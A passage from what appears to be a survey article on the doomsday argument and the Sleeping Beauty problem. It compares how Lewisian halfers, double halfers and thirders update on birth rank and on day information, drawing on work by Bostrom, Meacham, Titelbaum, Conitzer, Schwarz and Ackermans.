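One part of the halfer horn, the step from fewer people to an earlier end, does not depend on the baseline. The doomsday argument concerns the number of people, and a future with few people can still be long. Bostrom converts people into years for physicist J. Richard Gott's version of the argument, which gives a 75% chance that fewer than 180 billion people are still to come. With a steady population of 12 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity would reach 180 billion births in 1,200 years. If the population fell drastically, or people lived much longer, humanity could survive for millions of years with the same number of births.

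An early rank can favour the longer future. Suppose humanity will either stay numerous and die out in 10,000 years, after two trillion people have lived, or shrink to about 11 million people at a time and last another million years, with a total of 200 billion. Given an early rank, the smaller total is ten times more probable, so a halfer whose credence in each future was 1/2 should now have 10/11 in the million-year future. That is an increase whether or not the person making the comparison already knew their rank.

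How much this helps depends on how plausible a long, thinly populated future was to begin with. An early birth rank is equally likely whether a total of 200 billion people ends in a catastrophe next century or is spread over a million years, so learning it doesn't change the relative odds of the two. If, as Leslie thinks, the next few centuries will be heavily populated unless disaster strikes, most of the credence gained by small totals goes to disasters.

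### Lewis's later comparison

In *Synthese* in 2013, Lewis again rejected the doomsday argument but accepted Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that anyone who thinks advanced civilisations would run many conscious simulated minds should also think they are probably one of those minds. Lewis grants that both arguments draw surprising conclusions from reflection on where one is among a set of possibilities. In *A note on the Simulation Argument* (2011), Lewis had said only that the simulation argument was the better of the two. Whether or not Lewis relies on this difference, the simulation argument is about what kind of mind one is now, so it doesn't require inferring the number of people still to come from the total number.

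In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris lists Lewis among the philosophers who treat the simulation hypothesis as somewhat probable. By contrast, *Why doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion.

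## Checking which halfers are committed to the shift

Only some halfers have to become more confident of the smaller total when they learn that their birth rank is early, as the halfer in Peter Lewis's dilemma has done so far. The doomsday shift comes from conditionalizing on birth rank, just as David Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads comes from conditionalizing on "it is Monday". Double halfers keep their credence in heads at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday, and if they treat birth rank in the same way, their credence in the smaller total doesn't change either.

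| | Heads, on waking | Heads, after "it is Monday" | Small total, rank unknown | Small total, early rank known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1001 | 1/2 |

### The Halfer Rule

Double halfers need something to replace ordinary conditionalization. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, formulates a candidate called the Halfer Rule, on which only what you learn about the world, not what you learn about your place in it, should change your credences about the world. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, restates it as a procedure. You first give zero credence to the possible worlds (ways the whole course of events might go) that your evidence rules out. You then scale up your credences in the rest so that they add up to 1 and keep the same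 proportions.

Learning that it is Monday rules out no possible world, because Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2. Briggs thinks this is a good result, because Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed in 2008 that a Beauty who moves to 2/3 will accept bets that are certain to lose her money. Suppose she owns a ticket that pays $60 on heads. On Sunday she sells it for $30, which she thinks is fair. On Monday she thinks $40 is fair and buys it back, so she loses $10 however the coin lands.

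The rule works the same way in the doomsday case. If you learn that your birth rank is 60 billion, you learn that the world contains a 60 billionth human, which is true whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion. Your credence in the smaller total stays at 1/2. If your rank were 300 billion, it would fall to zero, because a world with only 200 billion humans has no such person. Under the Halfer Rule, then, learning your birth rank can rule out a small total but never raise your credence in it.

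Real people know much more about themselves than this. Suppose your memories are so detailed that even a population of 200 trillion would probably not include anyone with exactly those memories. The larger population is then about a thousand times more likely to contain such a person. Your memories therefore lower your credence in the smaller total to about 1/1001. Learning your rank brings it back to 1/2, because the 60 billionth human is equally likely to have those memories on either total. The double halfer still avoids the doomsday conclusion, but now favours larger populations just as a thirder does, and so faces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. Briggs objects to this kind of instability, in which adding irrelevant details can dramatically change the Halfer Rule's results, and counts it in favour of a rival Thirder Rule that weights each world by the number of positions you might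 occupy in it.

### Reasons for not updating

Meacham, in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs* (2008), defends the same rule, which Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle had proposed earlier. Under this rule, evidence that changes only where you might be within the worlds you consider possible should not change your credences in those worlds. Meacham compares credence to water in a tank divided into cells, one for each world. Ruling out a position within a world shrinks that world's cell and raises the water level there, but water moves between cells only when a whole world is ruled out. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in tails-and-Monday rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

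Meacham supports this with a thought experiment against David Lewis's view. An enemy who always carries out her threats says that at midnight she will start creating brains in vats with exactly your experiences, and that an hour later she will start destroying them. While the brains exist, a Lewisian halfer divides the credence that she is carrying out her threat equally among all the positions in that world, most of which belong to brains. As the brains are destroyed, the halfer loses most of that credence. If there were enough brains, the halfer ends up almost certain that the enemy did not carry out her threat, even though she always does.

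Meacham also assumes that copies of a person should be treated like repeated wakings, so the rule covers "which person am I?" as well as "which day is it?". It therefore applies to birth rank and to Bradley's case of one or two people. In Bradley's case, learning that you are person 1 leaves each hypothesis at probability 1/2, which Bradley finds implausible. A defender of Meacham can answer that both worlds contain a person 1, so you have learned nothing about which world is actual. The feeling that you might have been person 2 is evidence about the population only if your position resembles a random draw, and Bradley grants that talk of a selection procedure is a metaphor here.

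In *Sleeping Beauty and Self-Location: A Hybrid Model* (2007), Bostrom blocks the update differently, by dividing Beauty into short-lived stages. Before she learns the day, her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3, but that figure concerns a stage that doesn't know the day. Once she learns that it is Monday, she is a different stage, and there is exactly one stage with that knowledge whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bostrom therefore sets her new credence in heads at 1/2 without deriving it from the old one.

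According to Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Pust's reason in 2012 was that nobody can conditionalize on a belief whose truth or meaning depends essentially on a word like "today", under any of the three main accounts of such beliefs. Ackermans replies that many accounts now make sense of conditionalizing on such beliefs, most of them by amending the traditional rule.

Whether a double halfer escapes the doomsday shift depends on which of these reasons they accept. "I am the 60 billionth human" stays true for a person's whole life, unlike "Today is Monday." Meacham's rule does not distinguish between these two kinds of fact, but someone who objects only to updating on facts that change with time could keep heads at 1/2 on Monday and still let birth rank raise their credence in the smaller total. They would have a reason to resist a doomsday argument based on the premise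 that it is now early in human history, but not obviously a reason to resist one based on birth rank.

### Bostrom's reference classes

Bostrom also has a reply to the doomsday argument that doesn't depend on Sleeping Beauty. He keeps SSA but denies that your reference class must include every human who will ever live. If it includes only people with early birth ranks, you were certain to have an early rank whether the total number of humans is small or large, so your rank favours neither total. Bostrom claims that doomsayers haven't shown that the wide class is the right one, which leaves their argument inconclusive, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the narrow one is.

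The reference class cannot be arbitrarily narrow. In a large enough universe, someone will hallucinate any given observation. If you compare yourself only with people who have exactly your evidence, every theory of such a universe fits that evidence equally well, and no experiment can help you choose between them. Bostrom therefore rejects the narrowest class, but his argument still allows one that excludes people far in the future.

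The Halfer Rule faces the same difficulty, because it depends only on whether a world contains someone with your evidence. Meacham considers strange worlds in which scientists create a brain for every experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience will rule out many ordinary worlds but none of these, so your credence in the strange worlds grows. Meacham replies that this happens because the example includes only strange worlds that are bound to match your experience. People like us also give some credence to strange worlds that don't match, and experience rules those out too.

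### Are all halfers doomed?

In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024), Adelstein argues that only SIA avoids doomsday reasoning. One section is called "Halfers are doomed!". In its main example, Beauty will wake on infinitely many days unless a poker game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row. On waking, a halfer is almost certain that she will wake infinitely many times. She then learns that it is the first day. If she considered all the days equally likely, the probability of its being the first day, given infinitely many wakings, was zero. She therefore becomes certain that the game will produce ten royal flushes in a row.

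This works against a Lewisian halfer. An infinite number of equally likely days raises difficulties, but a very large finite number would work as well. The argument doesn't affect a double halfer. There is a first day whatever happens in the poker game, so the Halfer Rule leaves her credence in the royal flushes at their tiny chance.

The same is true of an example about human extinction. A device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. Suppose humanity will otherwise have a thousand times as many people, and everyone alive has an early rank. Someone who starts at 1/50 and then conditionalizes on their rank ends up about 95% confident that the number will be 47, while a double halfer stays at 2%.

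Adelstein argues that people who refuse to update violate the rules of probability. A double halfer who does not know her rank gives the smaller total a credence of 1/2. She will stay at 1/2 if she learns that her rank is early, and drop to zero if she learns that it is late. If the possible totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, she thinks an early and a late rank are about equally likely, so she expects her credence to fall to about 1/4 on average. Adelstein describes this as "heads I win, tails we're even", and thinks that anyone who expects such a fall should lower their credence now.

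Meacham's work suggests a reply. The rule against predictable changes holds when each possible world goes with exactly one of the things you might learn. "I am early" and "I am late" don't meet this condition, because in the larger population both are true of somebody. So the double halfer can break the rule without making a mathematical error. The result is still uncomfortable, because Beauty, wide awake and with her memory intact, knows that her credence in heads will fall on average from 1/2 to 3/8 when the researchers tell her the day. Nobody reading about the doomsday argument faces such a fall, however, because they already know that their rank is early.

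### Two-coin cases

Michael Titelbaum's *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012) adds a second fair coin to the experiment, which the researchers toss on Tuesday and which has no effect on anything. When Beauty wakes, she should consider how likely it is that today's coin will land heads. This happens if it is Monday and Monday's coin lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin does. A halfer gives the Monday possibility 1/2 and the Tuesday possibility 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. Double halfers rejected David Lewis's position to avoid having a credence above 1/2 that a fair, untossed coin will land heads, but they have such a credence in Titelbaum's case.

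Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), accepts that double halfers must go above 1/2 but argues that thirders are no better off. Beauty knows that today's toss is fair, which suggests a credence of 1/2. But she also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- 1/2 that there is just one toss on a day she is awake, and it lands heads
- 1/4 that there are two such tosses, one landing heads and the other tails
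- 1/4 that no such toss lands heads

Averaging over these gives 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8. Normally the more specific information about chances should take precedence, but here neither piece is more specific, because one concerns a single toss and the other a whole experiment. Pust concludes that the known chances do not settle the question, so the thirder's 1/2 is also unsupported.

Ackermans answers that the first item on this list is Monday's coin landing heads, and that giving it 1/2 on waking assumes the halfer position. Thirders have a reason to depart from the chance for Monday's coin, since being awake today rules out heads-and-Tuesday, but they have no such reason for today's coin. Double halfers must follow the chance for Monday's coin and depart from it for today's, and Ackermans thinks they have yet to justify this. This is a good objection to Pust's claim that the two sides are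 equally badly off, but it requires waking to count as evidence about the coin, which halfers deny.

Peter Lewis may avoid the embarrassment altogether, as Pust notes. In *Credence and self-location*, Lewis gives heads a credence of 1/2 but "heads and it is Monday" only 1/3, and the second figure belongs in Titelbaum's sum. If the two tails predicaments also get 1/3 each, the credence that today's coin lands heads is 1/2.

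Titelbaum's problem also disappears once Beauty learns that it is Monday, because she then knows that today's coin is Monday's coin, and a double halfer gives heads on that coin a probability of 1/2. The problem is a reason to doubt double halfing in general, but it doesn't commit double halfers who know their birth rank to a strange forecast.

Conitzer presents a harder case. Beauty wakes on both days, and the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, she can rule out only the world in which both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining worlds, which are equally likely, so the Halfer Rule gives a credence of 1/3 that they match. The same holds if she sees tails. On Sunday her credence in a match is therefore 1/2, even though she already knows it will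 become 1/3. When the researchers tell her the day, her credence returns to 1/2, although again she has learned nothing about whether the coins match.

Conitzer suggests that the rule could be repaired by treating the present waking as a random choice from all of Beauty's wakings in the actual world. This gives the right answer of 1/2 here, but a halfer who adopts it becomes a Lewisian halfer and can't escape the doomsday argument. By the same reasoning, learning that it is Monday raises the probability of heads to 2/3, and learning an early birth rank raises the probability of the smaller total to 1000/1001.

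### The state of Lewisian halfing

Schwarz gave Lewisian halfers a new defence in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-Ideal Rationality* (2025). On his view, the threat of amnesia prevents Beauty from following the ideal rules. Instead, she should choose on Sunday the policy that maximizes the expected accuracy of her later credences, averaging over the occasions on which she will next apply it. Schwarz finds that the best policy is to have a credence in heads of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday.

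In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) replies that this result depends on a detail of Schwarz's set-up, in which Beauty loses her memory only if the coin lands tails. In David Lewis's version she loses it on Monday night either way, and the same method then gives a credence in heads of 1/3 on waking. In Elga's version it gives 3/7. The method can also give badly wrong answers. If tails meant a million wakings, and Beauty learned the date immediately on all but the first two, the method would make her 99.9998% sure of heads whenever she woke without knowing the day. Ackermans shows that averaging only over wakings she cannot tell apart solves these problems and restores Lewisian halfing in all three versions. But if Beauty also cares about how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, the best credence in heads on waking drops to about 0.42, at least on one common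 measure of accuracy.

Ackermans's main objection is simpler. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, in which she knows that she is dreaming but not which day it is. She dreams whichever way the coin lands, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2, and some of it must go to heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that possibility, and conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads below 1/2. If she considered the four combinations of coin and day equally likely in the dream, her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

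A Lewisian halfer accepts conditionalization on this sort of evidence, so the easiest reply is that the original Beauty has no dreams. Ackermans answers that a dream gives her no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who didn't dream could still work out what she would have believed if she had. The Lewisian halfer must then explain why two people with the same relevant evidence should have different credences. Double halfers avoid this argument, since waking rules out no possible world and the Halfer Rule keeps their credence in heads at 1/2 throughout.

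Schwarz's defence and the dream argument are both hard to apply to birth rank. Schwarz relies on an earlier self who chooses a policy on Sunday, but nobody chose a policy before being born. The dreaming Beauty can wonder whether the researchers will wake her, but nobody could ever wonder whether they would exist. A Lewisian halfer who accepts the dream argument can no longer use the analogy with Beauty as a reason to believe in the doomsday shift, while someone who believes in the shift because of SSA alone can keep believing in it.
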